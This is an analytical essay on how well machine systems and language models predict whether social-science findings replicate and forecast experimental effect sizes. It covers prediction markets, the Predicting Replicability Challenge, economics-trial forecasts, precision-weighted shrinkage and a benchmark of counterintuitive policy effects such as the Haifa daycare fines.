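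Three teams built machine systems, called Synthetic Markets, MACROSCORE and A+. *Innovations in machine assessment of replicability* (Rajtmajer, Balaji and colleagues, 2026) lists their techniques, which include artificial markets, models that weigh measurable features of a paper, reasoning over a network of linked facts, and software that extracts the structure of a paper's argument. SCORE had many human judgements but few replication results, so the teams designed their systems to predict what experts would think of a claim. The systems matched the overall spread of expert scores modestly well but could not tell claims that replicated from claims that did not. A system can match the spread of scores by giving the right number of high scores, even if it gives them to the wrong claims.

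*Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* (Chakravorti, Fraleigh and colleagues, 2026) describes a version of the artificial market that first turns each paper into 41 features covering its statistics, authors, journal, funding and wording. The software then creates trading agents, each based on a past paper with a known replication result. An agent buys only the type of contract that matches its paper's result, either "will replicate" or "will not replicate", and bids only on new papers whose features are close to those of its own paper. During training, the software keeps the agents that make money, adds slightly altered copies of them, and removes the rest.

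A standard formula sets the price after each trade:

price of "will replicate" = e^(R/b) / (e^(R/b) + e^(N/b))

R and N are the numbers of "will replicate" and "will not replicate" contracts sold so far, and b is a constant that controls how far one trade moves the price. If b is 100 and the agents have bought 50 more "will replicate" than "will not replicate" contracts, the price is 62%. The market is in effect a weighted vote among similar past papers. The agents are bidding rules much simpler than language models, and none of them reads the paper's argument.

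When the SCORE results came out, Brian Nosek, director of the Center for Open Science, told The New York Times (2026) that AI was "picking up some kind of signal" but would need to be much more accurate to be used on its own.

### The Predicting Replicability Challenge

The Center for Open Science's *Predicting Replicability Challenge* (2025) was a public competition with three rounds and cash prizes. Teams could use language models or any other automated method. For each claim, they received the article's details, the sentence reporting the result and, where available, the effect size and p-value. They returned a probability that the claim would replicate. The replication results for the first two rounds came from SCORE, which had not yet published them, so a model could not have memorised them.

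| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline | October 2025 | January 2026 | June 2026 |
| Claims scored | 132 | 130 | 41 |
| Teams whose best model beat a Brier score of 0.25 | 0 of 10 | 15 of 15 | 8 of 15 |
| Share of all claims that replicated | 52% | 55% | 46% |
| Replication rate, top-rated fifth against bottom-rated fifth | 4 points apart | 78% against 33% | 61% against 29% |

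In Round 1, every team did better than random numbers would have, but worse than answering 50% every time. About half of the claims replicated whatever probability the models gave, so the forecasts had almost no relation to the results.

*Predicting Replicability Challenge*, a preprint on the first two rounds, reports that median AUC rose from 0.53 in Round 1 to 0.66 in Round 2, and median accuracy from 51% to 63%. Teams in Round 2 could train on the Round 1 results, which came from the same programme as the new test claims. Seven of the fifteen teams were also new, so better entrants may explain part of the gain. The Round 2 median AUC is still below the 0.76 that SCORE's human forecasters achieved, although the two groups judged different claims.

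Beating 0.25 takes little skill, because forecasting the overall replication rate for every claim is enough. Each team could also submit up to three sets of forecasts, and the published comparisons use whichever set scored best. The Center for Open Science wants models to score consistently below 0.20 before it regards automated prediction as a workable way to evaluate research.

Round 3 used claims from a different project, on health behaviour. The top-rated claims still replicated about twice as often as the bottom-rated ones, yet nearly half the teams did worse than a constant 50%. The Brier score has three parts, which show how this can happen:

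Brier score = uncertainty − resolution + calibration error

Uncertainty is r × (1 − r), where r is the share of claims that replicate, and it was about 0.25 in every round. A team therefore beats 0.25 only if it gains more from sorting the claims than it loses from stating the wrong probabilities. In Round 3, the claims with the highest forecasts replicated much less often than the models predicted.

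The Center for Open Science offers several explanations. Teams had trained on rounds in which more than half of the claims replicated, so their forecasts for the new set may have been about ten points too high. The new claims also came from a different source. And there were only 41 of them, so a fifth of the set is about eight claims.

The first explanation can't account for much by itself. If forecasts are otherwise well calibrated, adding ten percentage points to all of them raises the Brier score by 0.10 squared, or 0.01. That could raise a team's score from 0.245 to 0.255, but several teams had much higher scores than the rest. Their models were probably also overconfident, or had learned patterns that hold in SCORE's papers but not in health research.

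It is not yet known how much the winners relied on language models. The rules of the Center for Open Science's *Predicting Replicability Challenge* require every team to describe its methods publicly at the end of the competition, but no leading team's description appears to be available. The Center promised a fuller analysis for autumn 2026, but as of early December it does not appear to have been published. So the competition shows what automated methods can do, but provides little evidence about language models in particular.

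Language models have improved quickly at other kinds of forecasting. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI forecasting bots, but the margin was not statistically significant. A year earlier the professionals had won clearly. A current frontier model might therefore predict replications better than the competition results suggest, but success on general forecasting questions doesn't establish that.

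### Markets that mix people and AI agents

Combining people and machines might help if they make different mistakes. Chakravorti and colleagues tried this in April 2023 by letting researchers trade in the same markets as the artificial agents described above. They used 30 SCORE claims, five from each of six fields, whose replication results were still unpublished. The agents had learned from 402 earlier replications. Ninety-seven researchers took part, and each market ran for 12 hours. For 15 of the claims, the team also ran a separate market with only human traders for comparison.

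Chakravorti and colleagues conclude that the mixed markets matched or beat the agents in most fields, but the closing prices they publish support a more modest reading. Across all 30 claims, the agents alone got 17 right and the mixed markets 16. The agents' score took no skill, because their prices all fell between 0.61 and 0.76. They therefore predicted that every claim would replicate, and 17 did. Chocolate Lobster (a pseudonym), Huang and colleagues (2026) point this out in *PREreview of Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* and add that differences based on five claims per field could easily be noise.

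Brier scores for each kind of market can also be calculated from the closing prices. On all 30 claims, the agent-only markets score 0.249 and the mixed markets 0.246. Forecasting 57%, the actual replication rate, for every claim would also have scored 0.246. On the 15 claims for which all three kinds of market ran, the human-only markets score 0.244, the mixed markets 0.258 and the agent-only markets 0.262. These differences mean little on so few claims, and there is no sign that mixing people and agents produced better forecasts than either alone.

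Chakravorti and colleagues used a different measure, the average absolute gap between price and outcome, which rewards overconfidence. By that measure, a market that priced every claim at 100% would have had an error of 0.433, lower than both the mixed markets (0.454) and the agents (0.470).

### Simulating the participants

Researchers can also have a language model play the participants in an experiment instead of asking it for a forecast. *Identifying Non-Replicable Social Science Studies with Language Models* did this with four models and a set of old experiments. One experiment asked whether people would travel 20 minutes to another shop to save $20. People are more willing if the discounted item is cheap to begin with. The researchers gave a model the same questions 1,000 times in each set-up and ran the original statistical test on its answers. A significant effect in the original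 direction counted as a prediction that the finding would replicate.

They applied this to 14 findings from Many Labs 2, a large replication project. Nine of the 14 had replicated. They scored the models by F1, which combines the share of predicted successes that were real with the share of real successes that the model predicted. Mistral 7B, a small open model, reached an F1 of 0.77 at one setting, slightly below the 0.78 that results from predicting success for all 14 findings.

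At that setting the researchers could use only 11 of the 14 findings, and the published figures imply that Mistral predicted eight of them correctly. Predicting that every finding would replicate would have been correct for seven. The results also depended heavily on temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's answers are. GPT-4o predicted six of ten findings correctly at a temperature of 0.5 and three of ten at 1.0.

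One reason for this instability is that models' answers vary much less than people's. When nearly every simulated participant chooses the same option, even a trivial difference between groups is large when measured in standard deviations. One simulated effect was 21.6 standard deviations, while no effect in Many Labs 2 was larger than two. Sometimes the answers were so uniform that the researchers could not calculate an effect at all, and they counted these cases as predictions that the finding would not replicate. A model could therefore be credited with predicting a failed replication only because its answers were so uniform.

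The models' training data may also have included the answers. Many Labs 2 published its results in 2018, years before these models were trained, and many of its experiments are textbook classics. With 14 findings and possible contamination, the study demonstrates a method but can't show that it works.

### Which cues carry the signal

The p-value of the original study is one of the strongest predictors of whether a finding will replicate. Vu and Faridani (2026), in *How Replicable Are Statistically Significant Findings?*, based their forecast almost entirely on it. They first estimated how large true effects in a field tend to be, relative to the precision of its studies. For any given p-value, they then worked out which true effects could have produced it and how often a repeat study of the same size would detect them.

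Suppose that half of the effects in a field are small and half are large, and that a typical study has a 17% chance of detecting a small effect and an 85% chance of detecting a large one. Small and large effects produce a p-value of exactly .05 about equally often, so a finding with that p-value has roughly a 50% chance of replicating. A p-value of .001 is about 13 times as likely to come from a large effect as from a small one, so the chance of replicating rises to about 80%.

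Findings in real fields are less likely to replicate than those in this invented one. In experimental economics, a finding with a p-value of .05 has a 25% chance of replicating in a study of the same size, and one with a p-value of .01 has a 40% chance. The p-value must be below .00006 for the chance to reach 80%. The chances are even lower in psychology and general social science, as low as 10% for a p-value of .05. Actual replication rates are higher because replicators usually recruit more people than the original study.

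On earlier replication projects, this forecast had a lower Brier score than prediction markets did. The formula used only the p-value and the field, although the experts in those markets had read the papers. The formula is therefore a useful baseline for testing whether reading the whole paper improves a language model's forecasts.

The competition's teams, however, had p-values for many claims in Round 1 and still scored worse than a constant prediction of 50%. The link between p-values and replication may be weaker in SCORE's papers, because they cover more fields than the older projects' papers and include many studies of existing survey or government data. Or the teams may have used the p-values poorly.

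Sample size matters partly because larger samples measure effects more precisely. Vu and Faridani found that differences in typical sample size explain most of the differences in replicability between the literatures they examined. Once a forecaster knows a study's p-value and sample size, knowing its field may help little. SCORE found no field in the social and behavioural sciences that was consistently more dependable than the others across its tests of reproduction, reanalysis and replication.

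A paper's wording also helps predict whether its findings will replicate. Herzenstein, Rosario and colleagues (2024), in *The Language of (Non)Replicable Social Science*, collected 299 studies that other researchers had tried to replicate, 42% of them successfully. A model trained on facts about each study, such as its sample size, p-value, topic, authors and citations, had an AUC of 0.70 on studies it had not seen. A model trained only on the text describing the study also reached 0.70. A model using both reached about 0.72 and beat the facts-only model in 70% of 10,000 random splits of the data. Wording therefore adds some predictive information, but most of what it provides overlaps with the other facts.

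Papers that replicated tended to be detailed, complex and confident. Those that didn't replicate were vaguer and more positive, and used more language that projects authority. They also more often followed a classic story arc that sets up a dilemma and then resolves it. Herzenstein and colleagues suggest that authors sense how solid their results are and, perhaps without meaning to, write more persuasively when the evidence is weak. The study can't confirm this, because careful researchers may both run better studies and write more detailed reports.

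A claim's plausibility also helps predict whether it will replicate. In the 2015 project that retested 100 psychology studies, findings that raters considered more surprising replicated less often, as Bayes' theorem would lead us to expect, though the relationship was modest. A forecaster can therefore improve its average score by marking down every surprising claim, including the true ones, which is a problem for anyone trying to find sound contrarian claims.

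### Does the forecast judge the claim or the paper?

A forecaster can use all of these cues without asking whether one thing causes another. If two papers have the same p-value, sample size, authors and style, the artificial market gives them the same price, even if one has a good identification strategy and the other is badly confounded.

Some of the claims in the Predicting Replicability Challenge are not causal. One example from the Center for Open Science is that teenagers' expectations about having children were negatively associated with enrolling in a four-year college. That association could appear in every new sample even if the expectations had no effect on education, since family background might influence both. Even if a model correctly predicted that the finding would replicate, the prediction would not be evidence for or against a causal story that a popular book might build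 on it.

In economics, findings that are more likely to replicate can have less secure causal conclusions. Vu and Faridani estimate that a finding with a p-value of .05 has a 34% chance of replicating if it comes from a randomised trial, and a 43% to 50% chance if it comes from a natural experiment. Natural experiments do better mainly because they use larger samples, but randomised trials usually need weaker assumptions to establish a cause. A model trained only to predict replication could therefore learn to give higher scores to studies whose causal conclusions are easier to doubt.

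A forecast that a finding won't replicate doesn't mean that the claim is false. For a finding in experimental economics with a p-value of .05, Vu and Faridani estimate a 16% chance that the true effect is close to zero. If a replication of the same size fails, that chance rises only to 21%, because small studies often miss real effects. If the replication succeeds, the chance falls to 2%. So even if a model is right to give such a finding a 25% chance of replicating, that doesn't mean the claim has a 75% chance of being false.

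Most people also encounter claims outside the original paper, which makes the paper's cues hard for a model to use. Someone who asks a chatbot about a claim from a podcast will seldom supply the p-value, the sample size or the methods section. Even when Herzenstein and colleagues gave their model a paper's abstract, but not the rest of the text, its AUC fell to 0.65. A retelling in a popular book loses the original wording altogether. Unless the model finds the paper, it can judge the claim by little besides how plausible it sounds.

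## Can models forecast the result of an experiment they have not seen?

A model that has never seen the paper behind a claim can still estimate how large the effect should be, and readers can weigh a startling result against that estimate. If similar interventions usually change behaviour by a twentieth of a standard deviation and a small study reports a change twelve times as large, a sensible reader will believe only part of the reported change, and a good forecast shows roughly how much. Forecasting an effect differs from predicting whether a finding will replicate because the model has to give a size and a direction.

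### GPT-4 and 70 survey experiments

In an early test, *Can large language models help predict results* (Lippert, Dreber and colleagues, 2024) compared GPT-4's forecasts with the results of a single large experiment on emotions, gender and social perceptions. The forecasts correlated with the actual effects at 0.89, about the same as the pooled forecasts of 119 experts (0.87).

A much larger test appeared in *Nature* in 2026. Ashwini Ashokkumar, a psychology researcher at Harvard, and her colleagues collected 70 survey experiments on nationally representative samples of Americans, with 119,330 participants and 469 effects. The original researchers had preregistered every experiment, filing their plans before collecting data. Ashokkumar's team gave GPT-4 descriptions of hypothetical respondents, along with the experimental messages and survey questions, and asked how such people would respond,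 according to a commentary by Steve Bickley of QUT, an Australian university. The predicted effect was the difference in simulated answers between conditions. For example, if simulated readers of a message rated a policy 3.4 out of 5 and simulated non-readers rated it 3.2, the predicted effect would be 0.2 points.

GPT-4's predictions correlated strongly with the real effects and were about as accurate as pooled human forecasts. Combining the two was more accurate than using either alone, so GPT-4 and the human forecasters must have made partly different mistakes. In a second collection, made up of 15 megastudies (large experiments that each test many interventions), the correlations were lower but comparable to those for pooled expert forecasts.

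The correlation stayed high for the many studies that nobody had published or posted before GPT-4's training data ended, so GPT-4 probably didn't score well just by remembering published results.

The predicted effects were about twice as large as the real ones. Correlation doesn't measure this kind of error. If every forecast were exactly double the real effect, the correlation would be 1, but each forecast would be as far off as a forecast of zero. For example, if the real effect were 0.10, forecasts of 0.20 and zero would both miss by 0.10.

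Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *What Does Matching a Human Intervention Effect Establish?*, reanalysed 156 comparisons for which the original researchers had stated a hypothesis. They found a correlation of 0.81 between GPT-4's forecasts and the measured effects, but the raw forecasts had a mean squared error only 10% lower than always predicting zero. For each study, they then used the other studies to estimate how much GPT-4 exaggerated effects, and shrank its forecasts accordingly. This made the error 66% lower than always predicting zero. GPT-4 was therefore good at ranking effects, but its forecasts needed correcting before they could be used as estimates of effect size.

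They also counted how often a forecast matched the human result to within 0.20 standard deviations, after allowing for uncertainty in both. GPT-4 matched in 58 comparisons, but a forecast of no effect would have matched in 42 of those, so most of the matches are weak evidence of skill. The better evidence comes from the 84 comparisons where a forecast of no effect failed. GPT-4 matched in 16 of these, while a model producing only noise would have matched in one or two.

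GPT-4 is a 2023 model, several generations behind the current ones, so its results are a poor guide to what models can do now.

### Forecasting economics trials from their plans

*Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (Vivalt, 2026) tested newer models on a wider range of interventions. Economists often post the plan of a trial in a public registry before they have results. Vivalt took plans for studies whose results first became public in 2026 and had models forecast the effects directly, without simulating participants. The studies covered subjects such as AI tutoring, property tax appeals, school phone bans and savings in Kenya, and nearly all were randomised trials.

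Claude Opus 5 wrote questions from the plans, and GPT-6 Astra reviewed them. Neither model had the finished papers. One question was how much a set of treatments would change the probability, in percentage points, that a shop visitor buys something. Most of the 14,103 questions had no clear match among the published results. After further checks, 1,459 questions from 36 papers remained. The forecasting models had no web access and gave an average forecast and an 80% interval for each question.

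Vivalt scored each of six models only on papers released after its training data ended. For GPT-6 Astra, the newest, that left 862 questions from 21 papers released since May 2026. Its median absolute error was 0.053 standard deviations, and its mean squared error was 0.021. On the same questions, always predicting zero would have given a mean squared error of 0.040, and predicting the average effect in the other papers would have given 0.035. GPT-5.1 had a mean squared error of 0.030, and the other four models had 0.023 or 0.024, so most of the improvement came before the latest generation.

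Some of the remaining error comes from chance variation in the trials' estimates, so even a perfect forecast of the true effect would miss the reported one. Vivalt could subtract this variation for 538 of the questions. Astra's error on these was then about 0.015, against 0.038 for predicting zero and 0.032 for predicting the average of other papers. Its forecasts also exaggerated little, unlike GPT-4's. The line of best fit between forecasts and results had a slope of 0.86, where 1 would be ideal.

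A more demanding comparison is with a researcher who pools earlier studies of the same intervention. Vivalt used an older collection of development studies to estimate the mean squared error of this approach, which was 0.095. Effects in that collection were larger, which inflates the errors. After rescaling, the figure fell to 0.035, and Astra's advantage was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.12). It isn't clear that the model beats a good review of past evidence, though many new interventions have no such review.

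The models' uncertainty estimates were also mostly realistic. For five of the six models, the 80% intervals contained the reported result between 75% and 83% of the time. Only GPT-5.1, at 65%, was clearly overconfident. Errors tended to be larger when the intervals were wider, so interval width gave some indication of which results would be hard to predict. Human forecasters did worse on a related test. In *Forecasting Social Science*, DellaVigna and Vivalt (2025) analysed 53,298 forecasts of research results and found that people who were more confident in their forecasts were less accurate.

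All of this depends on the models not having seen the results. Vivalt excluded any paper with even one finding that had appeared early, whether in a seminar abstract, slides or a newspaper. Vivalt also had the models report any results they remembered. They reported none from the papers in the study but recognised some from papers Vivalt had already excluded, which suggests that the check can detect a leak. If leaked results explained the good scores, removing the best-forecast papers should have eliminated the models' advantage. Vivalt removed up to half of the papers this way, and every model still beat the average of the remaining papers.

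Some plans contained useful hints. For instance, the plan for a study of discrimination by nursing homes reported racial differences of 15, 11 and 20 percentage points from a pilot. Three papers with pilot findings supplied 611 of Astra's 862 questions, but Vivalt gave each paper equal weight, so removing those three changed little. Astra scored 0.023 on the rest, against 0.044 for predicting zero. The sample is a bigger limitation, because it has only 21 papers and they were selected for having detailed plans. Vivalt notes that such studies may be the easiest to forecast.

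### Where forecasts fail

A model that is accurate on average can still forecast a single intervention badly. In *Synthetic Participants for Real Interventions*, Batistoni, Beretta and colleagues (2026) used models to simulate the participants in two field trials on COVID-19 vaccination. In the Swedish trial, a payment of 200 kronor raised vaccination by 4.7 percentage points. Four models trained on related trials and surveys predicted effects of 45, 20, 8 and −5 points. GPT-4o predicted 4.2, but its training data may have included the published result. When the researchers instead trained models on a pilot sample from the trial itself, the forecasts became steadier but were still no better than could be expected from predicting no effect.

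A model can simulate people's answers realistically and still get a treatment's effect wrong. In *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, Li and Ji (2026) used three small language models to simulate 59,508 people from 62 countries who had taken part in an experiment with 11 climate interventions. The simulated answers were nearly as close to the real ones as the predictions of simple regressions fitted to human data. But the models' estimates of the treatment effects were off by about 9 percentage points, twice the regressions' error.

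The errors were largest for behaviour, partly because the models linked it too closely to belief. The correlation between belief in climate change and taking action was only 0.11 among real participants, but 0.39 among those simulated by GPT-4o-mini. The simulated responses seem to reflect an assumption that people who change their minds will change their behaviour, which is a plausible causal story but often wrong.

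These studies used older or smaller models than Vivalt did, and they had the models simulate people, whereas Vivalt asked for a forecast. Either difference could explain the worse results. Newer models can also underestimate effects, which is the opposite of GPT-4's error. Shao and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5.5 simulate people who learned how many others cared about climate change. On one index, the simulated people's beliefs about what others think moved by 0.065 standard deviations, while real people's moved by 0.351.

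Accuracy also varies by field. In *SciPredict* (2026), frontier models predicted the outcomes of natural-science experiments with 14% to 26% accuracy, compared with about 20% for human experts. In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (2026), Bansal, Pareja and colleagues asked five current models how proposed changes to a machine-learning program would alter its score. The best, Claude Opus 5.5, got the direction right for 82% of the changes.

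Bansal and colleagues' figures imply that the real change rose by about 0.8 for every 1.0 that Opus's prediction rose, so its predictions were slightly too bold. This is the relationship that someone using a forecast needs. Bansal and colleagues use the reverse one, and conclude that the models underestimate large changes because Opus's predictions rose by only 0.61 for every 1.0 that the real change rose. But that number would be below 1.0 even for well-calibrated forecasts, which vary less than outcomes because nobody can foresee the part that is due to luck.

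### Weighing a startling result against a forecast

Suppose that a model forecasts an effect of 0.05 standard deviations for some intervention, and that its uncertainty about the true effect has a standard deviation of 0.10. A study then reports an effect of 0.60 with a standard error of 0.25. That result is statistically significant (p is about .016) and large enough to make headlines. The standard way to combine the two numbers is to weight each by its precision, which is one divided by its squared uncertainty:

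combined estimate = (forecast × forecast precision + result × study precision) / (forecast precision + study precision)

The forecast has a precision of 1/0.10² = 100, and the study has a precision of 1/0.25² = 16. The combined estimate is (100 × 0.05 + 16 × 0.60) / 116, or about 0.13. This is more than double the forecast of 0.05 but still far below the study's figure of 0.60, and its 95% range runs from −0.06 to 0.31.

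These weights can be expressed as numbers of participants. A trial with two equal groups and a standard error of 0.25 has about 64 people, while a standard error of 0.10 would require about 400. Using the forecast this way therefore treats it as a 400-person trial, which is a lot of trust to place in a model. Gao, Han and Liang (2026), in *How Well Do LLMs Predict Human Behavior?*, measure models' knowledge in a similar way, though for facts about individuals and not for treatment effects. They found that a model's predictions were worth about 20 observations for hourly wages and about 600 for home ownership, so the right weight clearly depends on the question.

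The calculation assumes that the study is free of confounding and selective reporting. If the researchers tried several analyses and published the most striking, even 0.13 is too high. The forecast must also be independent of the study. If the model was exposed to the paper or its news coverage, the calculation would count the same evidence twice. Finally, the forecast must not systematically exaggerate effects, so GPT-4's predicted effects would need to be halved first. DellaVigna and Vivalt recommend shrinking human forecasts because people also overestimate effects on average.

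The stated uncertainty must be about the true effect. Vivalt's intervals are for the reported result, so they include the study's sampling error. In this example, such an interval would correspond to a standard deviation of about 0.27, and using that instead of 0.10 would give a combined estimate of 0.35. An uncertainty of 0.10 is also slightly optimistic for current models. After Vivalt removed sampling error, Astra's mean squared error was about 0.015, or a typical miss of 0.12. Using 0.12 as the uncertainty would make the combined estimate 0.15.

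The most troublesome assumption is that the forecast's uncertainty follows a bell curve. With an average of 0.05 and a standard deviation of 0.10, a bell curve puts the chance of a true effect of 0.60 or more at about one in fifty million. Suppose the true effect is 0.60 and the study reports exactly that. The combined estimate would still be nearly 80% too low, and it would take six studies of the same size, each reporting 0.60, to raise it above 0.30. The method protects against flukes by shrinking every surprising result, so it shrinks true ones too.

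A forecaster can reduce this problem by admitting that the forecast may be badly wrong. Suppose we keep the original forecast with 95% probability, but allow a 5% chance that the intervention is unusual, with an effect that could be far larger or smaller (a standard deviation of 0.50). The table shows the combined estimate when studies of different sizes all report an effect of 0.60.

| Standard error | Approximate participants | Bell curve only | With a 5% chance of an unusual effect |
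|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 64 | 0.13 | 0.17 |
| 0.10 | 400 | 0.33 | 0.56 |
| 0.05 | 1,600 | 0.49 | 0.59 |

The small study still counts for little, because chance could easily have produced its result. But a study of 400 people is now enough to overturn the forecast. We don't know whether models would give sensible probabilities to such extreme cases. Vivalt checked the 80% intervals, which don't show how a model divides the remaining 20% of the probability.

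### Accuracy on surprising results

A model can score well on average without being able to predict surprising results, because most effects in these studies are small and go in the expected direction. In a hypothetical set of 100 trials, every effect is 0.20 standard deviations in size, and the intervention works as experts expect in 95 trials and backfires in five. A model that predicts +0.20 every time has a mean squared error of 0.008, which is 80% lower than the 0.040 for always predicting zero. Its 80% intervals could contain well over 80% of the results, even though it gets the direction wrong in all five trials that would surprise experts.

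Vivalt's data are consistent with this. Few of the reported effects were harmful, and a handful of papers accounted for much of the error. Astra's mean absolute error, 0.098, was almost double its median, so its forecasts were usually close but sometimes far off. Vivalt asks whether economists should pursue more ambitious projects, given how predictable their results have become.

Splitting the results by how much they surprised experts would show whether models can forecast the surprising ones, but no published study appears to have done this. The existing evidence is indirect. In the experiment that Lippert and colleagues used, GPT-4 did about as well as the experts overall, but an overall correlation can't show how it did on the effects experts misjudged. *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results* (Zhu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) found that GPT-4o predicted the direction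 of an effect in five of six comparisons between groups, but these tested well-known biases, such as taking more risks when a choice is framed as a loss.

Some evidence suggests that models do worse when an answer is less familiar. Lehr et al. (2024) found that ChatGPT could simulate known results but had little success with highly novel data. *The AI interviewer* cites work in which GPT-4 reproduced 76% of the main effects in 154 psychology experiments but only 47% of the interactions, where the size of one effect depends on another factor. Interactions are often harder to guess, but they are also harder to measure, so some of GPT-4's apparent failures may have been errors in the original studies.

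A proper test would face the same difficulty. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) notes that researchers often treat a single noisy human study as the truth when they evaluate a model. This matters most for surprising results, which are more often flukes. A model that predicts a small effect where a study reports a huge one may be right, so scoring models against unchecked surprising results would penalise good judgement.

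Researchers could avoid this by using only surprising results from large studies or successful replications. They would also need forecasts that experts made before the results came out. The project that DellaVigna and Vivalt analysed has collected such forecasts and has results for 66 studies, so a first test may be possible without new experiments. For now, the closest available split is in *Thinking Fast, Thinking Wrong* (2026), which sorts the effects of real policies by what ordinary people would expect.

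## Do models accept effects that run against intuition?

The policy benchmark that makes this split contains 40 real policies, including New Jersey's 1992 minimum wage rise, American welfare reform and a fine for parents at Israeli daycare centres. Its author took each effect from peer-reviewed research and labelled it obvious, ambiguous or counterintuitive. Four models answered questions about each policy ten times under each of five prompts, for a total of 8,000 trials. The author interprets the results to mean that models have learned about counterintuitive findings but revert to intuitive answers when they reason about them. The results fit at least as well with the view that models can often accept a surprising effect but have more trouble accepting that a policy had no effect.

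### Two kinds of question

In two-sided questions, the model had to answer whether the outcome would have increased, decreased or not changed significantly without the policy. In one-sided questions, it was given a hypothesis about the policy and could answer only yes or no.

GPT-5.2 usually answered correctly even when an effect ran against intuition, scoring 94.5% on two-sided questions about such effects. The older GPT-4.1 scored only 43.2%. These questions cover only eight policies, though, so each policy is worth 12.5 percentage points, and asking about each one 50 times doesn't add any policies to the sample. Many of the studies are also well known, so GPT-5.2 may have memorized their results.

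Asking models to think step by step raised accuracy by 27 points on obvious findings but by only 14 on counterintuitive ones. The author borrows Kahneman's distinction between fast, intuitive thinking and slow, deliberate thinking, and suggests that the models' slow thinking only partly restrains their intuition. The prompt may explain part of this gap. The model was told to identify the main causal channels, look for confounders, and then choose the most likely direction, but it was never asked what studies of the policy had found. The most obvious effect of a fine is to make lateness more expensive, and a model that starts there will tend to reach the intuitive answer even if it could have recalled the study.

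In another prompt, "some analysts", who were invented, thought that the policy had no meaningful effect and that other factors explained any change. Models did substantially worse with this prompt than with the two that asked for reasoning. According to the answer key, the analysts were wrong about all eight of the two-sided counterintuitive policies. Their worry about other factors is sensible in policy research, but the prompt gave no evidence for it, so it should hardly have changed a model's answer.

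The case for intuition as the main obstacle weakens once we separate the two kinds of question. On two-sided questions, models got 68% right for obvious findings and 69% for counterintuitive ones. Any overall shortfall on counterintuitive findings must therefore come from the one-sided questions, which cover 13 of the 21 counterintuitive findings. These questions allow only yes or no, and the correct answer is always no. The benchmark has no obvious findings in this form, so the one-sided cases differ from the obvious ones in format and correct answer as well as in being surprising. A model that tends to expect an effect would fail these questions even if surprise had no influence on it.

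The yes/no format itself could also matter. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) compares models' yes/no answers with their internal activity as they process evidence about cause and effect. When the evidence in the prompt contradicted common sense, the internal activity still matched the evidence, but the answer was weak or misleading. A model that wrongly answers "yes" may therefore have taken in the evidence, though this doesn't help a user who sees only the answer.

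The labels aren't very reliable either. Three annotators, with backgrounds in economics, statistics and medicine, predicted the outcome of every policy and got between 63% and 65% right. Their agreement was only fair, at 0.32 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, so what surprised one often didn't surprise another. Differences between cases explain about two-thirds of the variation in models' accuracy, more than the choice of model or prompt. The author attributes this to intuitiveness, but cases also differ in how famous they are, how clearly the question describes them and how settled the evidence is.

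The last of these matters for the two cases models found hardest: daycare fines that increased lateness and concealed-carry laws that increased violent crime.

### Daycare fines

For *A Fine is a Price* (2000), Gneezy and Rustichini recorded late pick-ups at ten private daycare centres in Haifa for 20 weeks in 1998. After four weeks, six randomly chosen centres began to charge 10 shekels (less than $3) for each child whose parent came ten or more minutes late. They dropped the fine twelve weeks later. Averages calculated from the published data show how lateness changed.

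| Late pick-ups per centre per week | Before the fine | During the fine | After the fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six centres with the fine | 8.0 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
| Four centres without it | 10.0 | 9.2 | 8.3 |

The result is unlikely to be luck, even with only ten centres. Lateness grew more at every one of the six fined centres than at any of the other four. If the fine had no effect, six centres chosen at random would have a 1 in 210 chance of being the six with the largest increases.

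Gneezy and Rustichini's explanation is that parents had not known what would happen if they came late too often. Parents learned from the fine that the worst consequence was a small charge, and they still knew this after the fine ended. Gneezy and Rustichini don't claim that fines generally backfire, and they expect that a very large one would have stopped parents coming late.

The economist Ariel Rubinstein doubted the data. In October 2005, the economics website Econlib quoted his complaints that nobody had checked the accuracy of the research assistants' records and that he was not allowed to talk to the teachers. By then, *The Second Day-Care Center Study* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2005) had repeated the experiment at ten centres, this time recording each family's delays, and the managers had agreed that Rubinstein could call them. Lateness rose again after the fine began, and rose further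 after it ended. This answers part of his complaint, but the report is only a few pages long and comes from the same two researchers.

In 2020 a different team described the daycare situation to people in an online survey, and respondents said a fine would make them less likely to be late. This is weak evidence against the original result, because a survey records what people expect they would do, and the experiment is interesting because parents didn't behave as most people would expect.

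The claim about Haifa is probably sound, though independent researchers have yet to repeat the field experiment. But the benchmark's question about it is ambiguous. The question is what would have happened to lateness if the centres had not introduced the fine, and the answer in the key is "decrease", meaning that lateness would have been lower than it actually was. Lateness hardly changed at the centres without a fine, so a model with accurate information about the study could take the question literally and answer "no significant change". Some of the errors on this case may have arisen this way.

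### Concealed-carry laws

Right-to-carry laws allow almost any legal gun owner to carry a concealed handgun in public, either without a permit or with one that the authorities must issue on request. In 1997 John Lott and David Mustard reported that these laws reduced violent crime, and offered the neat explanation that criminals hold back when any victim might be armed. In the benchmark's answer key, the laws increase violent crime.

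For a long time, the evidence did not favour that answer. In 2005 the National Research Council essentially concluded that the data could not show whether the laws raised or lowered crime, according to Moody and Marvell (2018) in *The Impact of Right-to-Carry Laws*. With more years of data, Donohue, Aneja and Weber (2019), in *RTC Laws Increase Violent Crime*, estimated a 9% rise in violent crime by comparing states over time, and a rise of about 14% after ten years using a second method, synthetic control. A synthetic control is a weighted mix of other states whose crime rate tracked that of the state being studied before its law changed. For Ohio, Ben-Michael, Doucette and colleagues (2024), in *Statistical methods to estimate the impact of gun policy on gun violence*, used a mix of 60% Rhode Island, 20% Hawaii and 20% California.

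Moody and Marvell (2019) objected that the 9% estimate depends on giving populous states more weight, and that their own synthetic controls showed no significant net effect across 33 states. Donohue and colleagues replied that coding errors spoil every estimate in the critique. Separately, Ben-Michael and colleagues note that violent crime was already rising in the adopting states relative to the others in the years before the laws passed, so an ordinary difference-in-differences comparison is not credible. Their synthetic controls matched the earlier trends much better.

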